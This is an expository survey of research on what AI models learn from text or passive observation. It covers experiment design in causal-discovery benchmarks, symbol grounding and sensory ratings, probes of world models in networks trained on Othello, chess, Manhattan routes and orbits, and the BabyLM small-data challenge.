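When the machine needed a combination, 69 per cent of the people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched, although the watchers had seen the same evidence. One possible reason is that people choose tests that address their own doubts and stop when they feel sure, while a watcher may have had different doubts or needed a few more tests.

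A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12 per cent of them identified the right objects, far fewer than among people who only watched. Learners may do worse when the results they see don't match their actions than when they don't act at all, as with the kittens that could move their legs without changing what they saw.

Six language models also played, always choosing their own tests. When the machine needed a combination, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 games, and DeepSeek's chat model found both in one of 24. Of the 51 people who chose their own tests in that version, 34 found both. Samiei and colleagues say that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but they never had the models watch instead, so their study can't show whether choosing helped.

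*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) set language models a harder problem. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome with a fixed budget for observations and experiments. If A affects the outcome only through B, changing A will change the outcome even though A isn't a direct cause. To find this out, an experimenter has to hold B fixed while changing A. The variables had random names so that the models could not recall the answer from their training text. *CausaLab* (2026), another test of experimentation, describes the worry that models will recall answers in this way as the "causal parrot" concern.

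Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when it received data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when it received data from experiments that did not. It seldom held the other variables fixed in the experiments it ran itself. Across all 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5 per cent of the errors to how the models designed their experiments, and few to how they interpreted the results.

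A larger budget helped, but mostly by letting the model test more variables. With 125 times the budget, the share of exact answers rose from 17 to 78 per cent, but only 15 per cent of attempts at that budget included an experiment that held the other variables fixed. The standard budget was large enough for a good experimenter, since a fixed statistical procedure that tested each variable properly succeeded with it in 299 of 300 trials.

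Some language models do not have this weakness. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without any prompting and found exactly the right causes every time in one set of problems. Two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted were exactly right 60 and 53 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues then gave a written five-step procedure to three models that had never run a controlled experiment on their own. All three began to run them, and were exactly right 87, 73 and 40 per cent of the time.

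Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can supply the behaviour but not the capability. Their results seem to support a weaker claim, since two of the three instructed models did better than two of the three that needed no instructions. As with Chinchilla's example games, a short text was enough to get the models to use a procedure that they could follow but did not use on their own.

An earlier test also found language models weak at choosing experiments, but its results are preliminary. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a conventional statistical method scored 42.7 per cent at recovering causal arrows, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9. Random guessing scored 23.6, partly because the test problems contained so many arrows that guesses were often right. Deb and colleagues present these results as a check on the test itself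 rather than an assessment of the models.

These tests can't show whether passive training caused the weakness, or whether interactive training removed it in GPT-6 Astra. Developers train such models both passively and interactively, and none of the studies compared versions of one model with and without the interactive stage.

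## Text-only language models and knowledge of the senses and the body

People born blind learn a lot about colour from what others say, but they also hear, touch and move. A language model trained only on text has no senses. According to two well-known arguments, such a system cannot know what its words mean.

### Two arguments about meaning, and what they predict

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the first argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), using the example of a dictionary in an unknown language. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher it, because she knows what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language would go endlessly from one string of meaningless marks to another. Harnad concluded that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who read them, unless something connects at least some of the symbols to the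 world. Other symbols can then be defined using the connected ones. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn what "zebra" means from the description "a horse with stripes", and could pick out the first zebra she meets.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the second argument with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a highly intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict how each person replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It copes well with small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know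 what bears or sticks are and has no similar message to imitate.

Both arguments are mainly about meaning. If knowing what "bear" means requires some link to bears, a text-only model does not know it, whatever its test scores. Whether the model is handicapped depends instead on what it does badly. Harnad's argument does not strictly imply that an ungrounded system will give bad answers, but it suggests that the system's knowledge will be worst where words depend most on the senses, and that adding a sense will help. The octopus argument predicts that even a fluent system will fail on new problems about physical things.

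Real language models are trained on far more text than the octopus overheard, including wildlife advice and survival manuals, so a sensible answer about bears and sticks wouldn't refute Bender and Koller's argument. A fair test needs a problem that the training text does not already solve.

### How closely the models' ratings match people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with human ratings from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the scales, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, were not directly about the senses. Six measured how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, counting sensations from inside the body as a sense. Five measured how much people experience it by moving the hands,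 legs, mouth, torso or head. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers asked them how much humans experience these things.

For each scale, Xu and colleagues calculated how well individual people agreed with one another and how well each model agreed with individual people. They counted a model as matching people unless there was credible evidence that it agreed with them less than they agreed with one another.

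| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | Other three models | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |

Agreement was lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, and lowest for movement. The researchers detected more shortfalls on the sensory and movement scales even though they had far fewer pairs of people to compare there. Smaller samples make a shortfall harder to detect, so they cannot explain this result.

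All the sensory and movement matches came from GPT-4. On sight, touch and hand movements, it agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with one another. This may be because a model trained on many people's writing gives ratings closer to an average, with fewer of the quirks in one person's ratings. An average usually agrees with individuals better than they agree with each other.

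A model could do well on each scale separately and still misjudge which things are alike. Suppose people rate smell and taste out of 5 and give pasta (4, 5), noodles (3, 5) and roses (4, 0). Pasta and roses have the same smell rating, but on both scales together they are √(0² + 5²) = 5 apart, while pasta and noodles are √(1² + 0²) = 1 apart. Xu and colleagues calculated such distances for every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two sets. The match was again best on the non-sensory scales. OpenAI's models did much worse on movement than on the senses, while Google's did about equally badly on both.

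The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results on movement, but the ratings cannot show which is right. People may seldom describe their movements, in which case more text about movement should help. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, in which case more text should not help.

The models are also old. The researchers collected the ratings from OpenAI's models in 2023, though they later found that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. Only two of the four main models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, were trained on text without images. Google's Gemini was trained on images too, but still did not match people on any of the sensory scales.

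### How text can carry information about colours and sounds

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar two sounds, colours or tastes were. This comes closer to testing whether a model knows what things sound, look or taste like than asking it how strongly people experience a flower by smell. The six modalities cover only three senses, since pitch, loudness, timbre and spoken consonants all belong to hearing.

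The models' answers correlated with people's in every case. The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour, but only 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. On consonants, the answers from two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.63, so GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and GPT-4 rated them that way too. It can't have relied on a table of standard notes, because its ratings were just as good after the researchers shifted every frequency slightly away from any standard note. But the questions gave the frequencies as numbers, and a note an octave higher has twice the frequency, so a person who had never heard music could work out the same answer with a calculator and a chapter on harmony. When the model explained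 its ratings, it mentioned octaves for 10 of the 13 pairs with an exact 2:1 ratio.

Colours also appear in text, because web pages specify them with codes such as "FFA500", a shade of orange, and these codes appear near ordinary sentences about what the page shows. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) describe this as a textual analogue of learning across the senses in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*. They asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated 71 colours, given as codes, with concepts from "carrot" to "justice", and its ratings correlated strongly with people's.

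The researchers then tested the ratings by using them to choose chart colours whose meanings readers could guess. Some of the colour schemes based on GPT-4's ratings worked better than those based on human ratings. But GPT-4 had also learned from images, so this result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence from a much simpler system, a map of Chinese words built only from text. The map places words that appear in similar contexts close together. Native speakers had rated the words on the same six senses and five kinds of movement. The researchers fitted a simple formula to nine tenths of the words to predict these ratings from a word's position in the map, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this until they had tested every word.

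The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.78 for sight to 0.39 for taste. For example, people rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste, and the formula gave it 3.0. The correlation for taste is low partly because more than 80 per cent of the words scored below 1, which left little variation to predict.

Text contains a good deal of information about which experiences go with which words. But the formula could extract that information only because people's ratings linked positions in the map to the senses. Nothing in the map itself marks one direction as "tastes of something". This is Harnad's problem on a small scale. In this case, ratings of some words were enough to make the rest of the map much more useful.

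### What adding images changes

If a model lacks knowledge because it lacks senses, training it on images should help, most of all with knowledge of what people see. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. In both pairs, the model trained on images tended to gain most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained 70 per cent of the variation in gains for the OpenAI pair and 26 per cent for the Google pair. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because seeing a rough surface tells you something about how it feels.

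But the models in each pair also differed in size and in the rest of their training. Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour. GPT-4's correlation with people was higher than the other models' average by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which photographs don't record. Better training on text would explain this more easily than training on images. Showing GPT-4 the colours didn't help either. Its judgements correlated with people's at 0.77 when it saw the colours, 0.79 when it read their names and 0.84 when it read their codes.

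Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a better-controlled comparison. They compared each language model that had been further trained on images with the text-only model it came from. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, what shape results from folding a rectangle in half, and whether your elbows are above your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

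Across four such pairs, the models trained on images scored on average only 2.32 percentage points higher than their text-only partners. In the largest pair, with 72 billion parameters each, the text-only model scored 62.3 per cent and the model trained on images scored 63.9 per cent. A second test measured whether a model represented a word such as "dry" internally as closer to "waterless" than to "wet". The models trained on images did no better overall on this test than their text-only partners. But CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions, had the best score on words for visual properties, so the way a developer uses images may matter.

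Sight could still help a language model despite these results. Yang and colleagues point out that when developers train language models on visual data, they usually use still pictures with captions. A caption names what is in a picture but rarely explains what would happen if someone folded or turned the object. The model also cannot choose where to look, because other people took the pictures.

Most of these questions have answers that, unlike ratings, don't depend on what people happen to feel, so wrong answers are better evidence of a handicap. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 per cent right and people got 86 per cent. The model beat people on hearing, touch, taste and smell, with 92 per cent against 88, but did badly on the visual questions, with 60 per cent against 85.

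That is hard to explain by missing senses, since these models have never tasted anything and many of them have seen millions of pictures. The kind of question matters more. Most questions about taste or touch compare familiar things, such as coffee and corn, whose properties people often mention. Many visual questions require the model to imagine the result of turning or cutting a shape, which may appear nowhere in its training text. The models' difficulty therefore fits the octopus argument better than it fits a simple lack of sensory facts. It need not be a permanent limit of learning from symbols, since networks trained only on sequences of game moves can develop an internal picture of the board.

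The comparison with people is imperfect because only seven students took the test and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The students also got just 66 per cent on one set of colour questions, so some of the answers marked as correct may be debatable. Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on some of the questions, which raised its overall score on others from 58 to 79 per cent. It reached only 67 per cent on the three kinds of question that require the most spatial reasoning, compared with 91 per cent for people. The same training did not significantly improve another family of models.

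### Asking for a list and asking for a rating

More recent models still differ from people, but the size of the difference depends on how researchers ask. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". People often explain such words through feelings and situations they remember.

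In one experiment, each model listed four things it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers used another model to sort the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. They then checked whether, for example, the nouns that led people to mention feelings also led each model to do so.

The best model's correlation with people, averaged over the four categories, was 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models produced more associations with other words than people did, and fewer feelings. They mentioned sensations and movements about as often as people did, but for different words. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

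Translation can't be the main reason for the gap, although the people had answered in German and the models worked from English translations. In a second experiment, which needed no translation, the best correlation was 0.33, against 0.91 between groups of people. It may matter more that individual quirks average out in a group of people, while ten lists from one model may be more like ten lists from one person, and a single person would probably not reach 0.97 either.

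The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked for ratings. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models tended to give more humanlike ratings, but not more humanlike lists.

This contrast suggests that the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do unless a question requires it. Chlapanis and colleagues found further signs of this inside two smaller models. Some internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can isolate) were more active for words that people rate highly on a particular scale. When the researchers strengthened a feature related to social life, the share of social answers in the model's lists rose by 14.7 percentage points.

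The request to list what comes to mind may also be a different task for a model than for a person, who can report a memory of being treated unfairly. The model has no such memory and writes a list that looks like a good answer.

Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the excess of word associations to training on predicting text, and doubt that larger models or better text will remove it. Larger models did no better, which supports their view. But people often write about their feelings, so a system that only predicted human writing would not have to answer like a dictionary. Developers also train chatbots to give clear and helpful answers, which could favour definitions over memories.

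### Correcting the ratings with a few thousand words

If the information is already in the model, a little further training might make it easier to use. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini to reproduce people's ratings of 2,358 English words on the 11 sensory and movement scales. They then tested it on 1,572 other words.

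The distances between words in the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with those in people's ratings before this training and 0.72 afterwards. The initial result was poor for a model that accepts images. Its initial ratings of how visual a word is had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although the much older GPT-4 had matched people on this scale in the study by Xu and colleagues. Such results evidently depend heavily on the model and on how researchers ask the question.

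Some of the improvement carried over to ratings that the training did not cover. Training on Dutch words raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The correlation for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can substantially narrow the gap without expensive training on other kinds of data. They also find that the words the model rated most accurately before training were not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards, and infer that the training reorganised the model's knowledge instead of improving it evenly. That may be so, but a few thousand lists of numbers can't have taught the model what thousands of other things look and feel like. It seems more likely that they taught it how to express what it had already learned from text, as the ratings did for the formula that Chen and colleagues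 fitted to their map of words.

The new skill was also narrow. Wu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. This copy's ratings were no better than the original model's on 5 of the 11 scales and only slightly better on the rest. If practice on questions about the senses had given the model a general understanding of bodily experience, its ratings should have improved much more. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a model that has learned to give human ratings gets better at answering such questions.

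### When a difference from people is a handicap

Most of these experiments measure how much a model resembles people, which is useful for psychologists studying human concepts. But a system can differ from people and still perform well. GPT-4 chose different chart colours from the ones people's ratings would have produced, and some of GPT-4's choices worked better.

The lists in *The Grounding Gap* are good evidence that models' associations can differ greatly from people's without handicapping the models in general. If models needed human-like associations to reason well, the most capable ones should have produced the most human-like lists, and they did not. The difference might still matter for particular tasks, such as comforting someone, where part of the skill is bringing up the right feeling without being asked.

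Another result might seem to show that models that resemble people more are also more capable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples, the text-only model LLaMA3-70B was right 89 per cent of the time. Its internal representations also predicted which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. These predictions were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and 43 per cent for an older map of words.

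Models whose representations were organised more like LLaMA3-70B's did better on a range of reasoning and language tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. But the comparison is with another capable model, not with people, and capable models could resemble one another because they learned from similar text. The experiment with pictures does show that learning how words relate can capture part of how people judge things by sight, which the dictionary argument might lead one to doubt.

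Learning from text can also be inefficient, even where a model ends up matching people. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child needs far less data to learn that flowers smell. The comparison is not quite fair, because the child inherits a brain shaped by evolution, but it supports the milder claim that learning about the senses from text takes far more data than learning about them from experience.

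To show that a text-only model is handicapped in what it can do, researchers would need a task where success doesn't depend on resembling people. They could build odd structures from household objects, describe each one in words and ask which way it will fall when someone removes a particular piece. Nobody would have written about these structures before, and the researchers could check the answer by removing the piece. They could give the same questions to a text-only model, a copy trained further on video, and another copy that had practised moving objects. A further copy would need an equal amount of extra training on text, in case any extra training improves the answers.

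If both the video and the practice helped, the text-only model would have been missing information that a passive learner could still get. If only the practice helped, that would be evidence for learning by acting. If the extra text worked just as well, the model would have needed only more text, not video or practice.

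## Sequence models trained only on game moves, taxi routes or orbits

Some researchers create all of a network's training data from a process with known rules, such as a board game, so that they can be sure a test is new to the network. They train the network to predict the next item in each sequence, then compare what it has learned with the rules.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

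In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games in which every move was chosen at random from the legal ones. The network was given no board or rules, and each square was represented by an arbitrary symbol. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that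 began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the network's internal activity using a probe, a small separate program that learns to read information from that activity. At each point in a game, a layer of the network produces a list of 512 numbers, and the probe uses them to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. If it predicts well for positions it was not trained on, the numbers must carry information about the board. Because a probe might work out some of the answer by itself, the researchers also tried it on an untrained network.

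A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers, was wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for the untrained network. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe also works if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black. So a probe can fail because it is trained to predict the information in the wrong form.

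A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. To test for this, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one square had changed. They left the list of moves as it was and checked which moves the network now predicted.

Across 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. It did equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The network's predictions therefore depend on an internal board that it learned from lists of moves alone.

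### A street map with impossible roads

A network can predict legal moves very accurately while having learned almost nothing about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Its illegal moves appear only once the game has gone on long enough for a column to fill.

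They applied this idea to Manhattan, whose map they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west. A transformer trained on shortest routes nearly always predicted a legal next turn. It found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from the model's internal activity.

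Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the networks' routes implied. They used real streets wherever a route allowed and added a false street only when a route made no sense otherwise. The resulting maps contained streets that left an intersection to the north-west but led east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the rate the networks made them, the map they drew was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the networks' maps.

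They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. Someone with an accurate map could plan a new route. But when they replaced 1 per cent of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent of turns, it fell to 8 per cent.

### What random data adds

Another network learned from random walks through the same streets. It coped far better with detours.

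| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Recognises continuations that are legal from one place but not another | 20% | 100% |
| Route is valid with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Route is valid with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
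| Route is valid with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

Like other expert records, the shortest routes never show a recovery from a mistake. They also contain neither forbidden turns nor legal but wasteful ones, so they don't distinguish the two. Random walks include plenty of wasteful turns, so a turn that never appears is probably forbidden. The network did not choose these walks, but it benefited from the exploration in them, as the passive game-playing agents did from exploratory records.

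The comparison is not quite fair, because there were 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes, and the network trained on random walks was 17 times larger. But Vafa and colleagues also trained an equally large network on 31 million routes that were the shortest after they made small random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic. When they replaced 10 per cent of its turns, only 3 per cent of its routes were valid. Ten times as many routes and a much larger network had not helped, which suggests that the variety of the random walks mattered more than their number.

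Othello shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues trained a second network on championship games, and it predicted illegal moves 5 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of moves at random, this network completed only 5 per cent of games legally, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games. But the random games outnumbered the championship games by nearly 180 to one, so quantity could explain much of the difference.

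In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks on random chess games and on high-quality games between people or chess programs. They then measured how often each network made an illegal move against an opponent that always played legally. When the opponent chose its moves at random, a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for one trained on 8 million games between chess programs. With 500,000 training games of each kind, the figures were 95 per cent for random games and 82 per cent for high-quality games.

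This result may mean that skilled games teach the rules of chess better, or only that a network that has learned to play well beats a random opponent quickly enough to avoid strange positions. Another of Balogh and Jelasity's results fits the second explanation. They trained a network on the same games between chess programs, but to give every legal move equal probability instead of predicting the move played. This training did not favour good moves over bad ones, and the network made an illegal move in 91 per cent of games.

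None of the chess networks was fully reliable. The most effective opponent picked whichever move made an illegal reply most likely, and it drew an illegal move in at least 97 per cent of games against every network trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of their networks, the board that a probe could read had no causal role in the predictions. So we can't assume that a network uses an internal board just because the Othello network did.

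### An accurate map and a lost position

A map reconstructed from a network's mistakes may differ from the map inside it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the taxi network trained on random walks and found an accurate map of Manhattan. Almost every intersection had its own recognisable pattern of activity. When they activated the pattern for one intersection and then gave the network a turn as input, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of the streets they tested.

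The network used this map. Beckmann and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of its position to an intersection next to the destination, and checked whether its next move would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99 per cent of the intersections they could test. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed this signal, the network still made legal turns but struggled to reach distant places.

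The network made the illegal turns because it lost track of its position. It stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in layers of 1,600 numbers, so the patterns overlap. When the pattern for the true intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true intersection. Most of these errors don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

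The network's signal for the true intersection was weakest when it had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test that produced the strange map. Repeated detours also led the network into these situations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal, the probability of an illegal turn fell substantially.

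They also challenge one of the scores in the table. The network trained on random walks often accepted different continuations after two routes to the same place, which looks like a failure to recognise the place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs, and the network's internal representation of its position was correct at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors arose later, as the continuations led into unfamiliar situations.

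These results support the view that the network trained on random walks learned an accurate map, but they do not make its routes more reliable. A network with an accurate map can still take a wrong turn if it is mistaken about where it is. The results suggest training it on more examples from long journeys where the destination is still far away. A network that drove during training would encounter such situations through its own wandering, much as a learner trained with DAgger encounters the grass beside the road, but someone could also add them to a passive dataset.

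### Predicting orbits without gravity

Newton's law of gravity gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer on the positions of the planets and suns. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

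Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by giving it a small amount of further training on a new task and examining how it filled in the missing answers. A person who understands gravity needs only a few measured forces to work out the others, because she knows that the force depends on mass and distance. They call the test an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. Unlike the probes in the Othello study, it does not read the network's internal activity.

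The researchers made 100 small training sets in which the answers depended only on the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the sun. After training on a set, the network often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones. When the researchers gave it 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

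Finally, they trained the network on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance or the other mass.

Part of this task would be impossible from the orbits alone, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two of the true forces from each system in the test, so it only had to account for the changing distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

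The same paper finds that a network can represent just enough of an Othello board to predict legal moves. A network trained to output the whole board often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This fits Beckmann and colleagues' finding that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

But what a network learns from predicting moves can still be useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained two transformers to judge which colour had more discs on the board. The one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, and the other 75 per cent.

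They also gave a small version of the force test to three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw a planet's positions and ten of the forces on it, without being told that these were forces, and predicted most of the others poorly. The models had surely read Newton's law many times, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

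### Fitting ellipses or calculating forces

The orbit network may have failed in large part because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. The symbols did not indicate which intervals were neighbours, so the network had to learn this as well as the orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared inside the network as four blurred clouds, which made it hard to work out the distances on which gravity depends.

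In smaller experiments, more data helped the network represent position more accurately, but the gains shrank as the data grew. Cutting the number of symbols to 128 helped far more. Liu and colleagues then replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to recover from its own inaccuracies. The network then predicted more accurately than networks using symbols, but it still did not represent the force of gravity precisely.

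That changed when the researchers let it see only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, which depends on gravity. A linear probe of that network could account for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force, compared with about 90 per cent when the network saw 100 positions. The network that saw 100 positions had instead learned the size and shape of the planet's elliptical path, which is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

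Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by keeping the strength of the sun's gravity the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A probe alone also can't show that the network uses the force. Still, their results suggest that the original failure was not due to a general limit on learning from observations.

The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because small errors in individual positions affected it less. Training for accuracy on ordinary orbits therefore does little to favor calculating forces. Calculating forces should help when something changes a planet's orbit, such as a collision. The planet's positions before and after the collision lie on different ellipses, so a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will make poor predictions until all 100 come from after the collision. A network that calculates the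 force from two positions should recover within a couple of steps.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test it on collisions. A learner that could knock planets off course during training would soon learn that ellipses don't describe every path, and a passive learner might learn this too if its records included planets that something else had knocked off course.

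## Language models given a child's amount of text, or text with subjects and years removed

A language model trained only on text from before 1931 has no information about who won the 1966 football World Cup. It could calculate that 30 July 1966, the date of the final, was a Saturday, because its training text covers the rules of the calendar. If the question includes a report of the match, the model should be able to find the winner there. If it still can't, it lacks an ability as well as the fact.

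Researchers have restricted the training text of language models by amount, by subject and by date. In all three cases, it matters whether the model lacks facts or an ability. Some missing facts have to come from outside, while a capable model can infer others from its training text. A missing ability is a more serious handicap, because supplying the facts doesn't remove it.

### A child's amount of text

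The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train a language model on roughly as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in 2023. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which the organisers rounded up to a limit of 100 million. A harder version allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. For comparison, the organisers tested Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times the larger limit.

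The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cupboard are missing" and "The keys to the cupboard is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model trained on 100 million words scored 86 per cent, and Llama 2 scored 84. The best model trained on 10 million words scored 80.

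The small models did less well on tasks that test understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best scored 79 per cent and Llama 2 scored 84. The small models also had extra training on each task, while Llama 2 was given only examples in its prompt.

So a model can learn most of the grammar in this test from a child's amount of text, but the leading models read that text many times over. The 2023 winner went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words in total. A child who hears 7 million words a year would need over 6,000 years to hear that many. From the third round, in 2025, the organisers allowed only about ten passes.

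Later rounds have not raised the top grammar score. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the leading entries and found that the best was GPT-BERT, from 2024, which scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and the combined judgement of 20 people scores 96 per cent.

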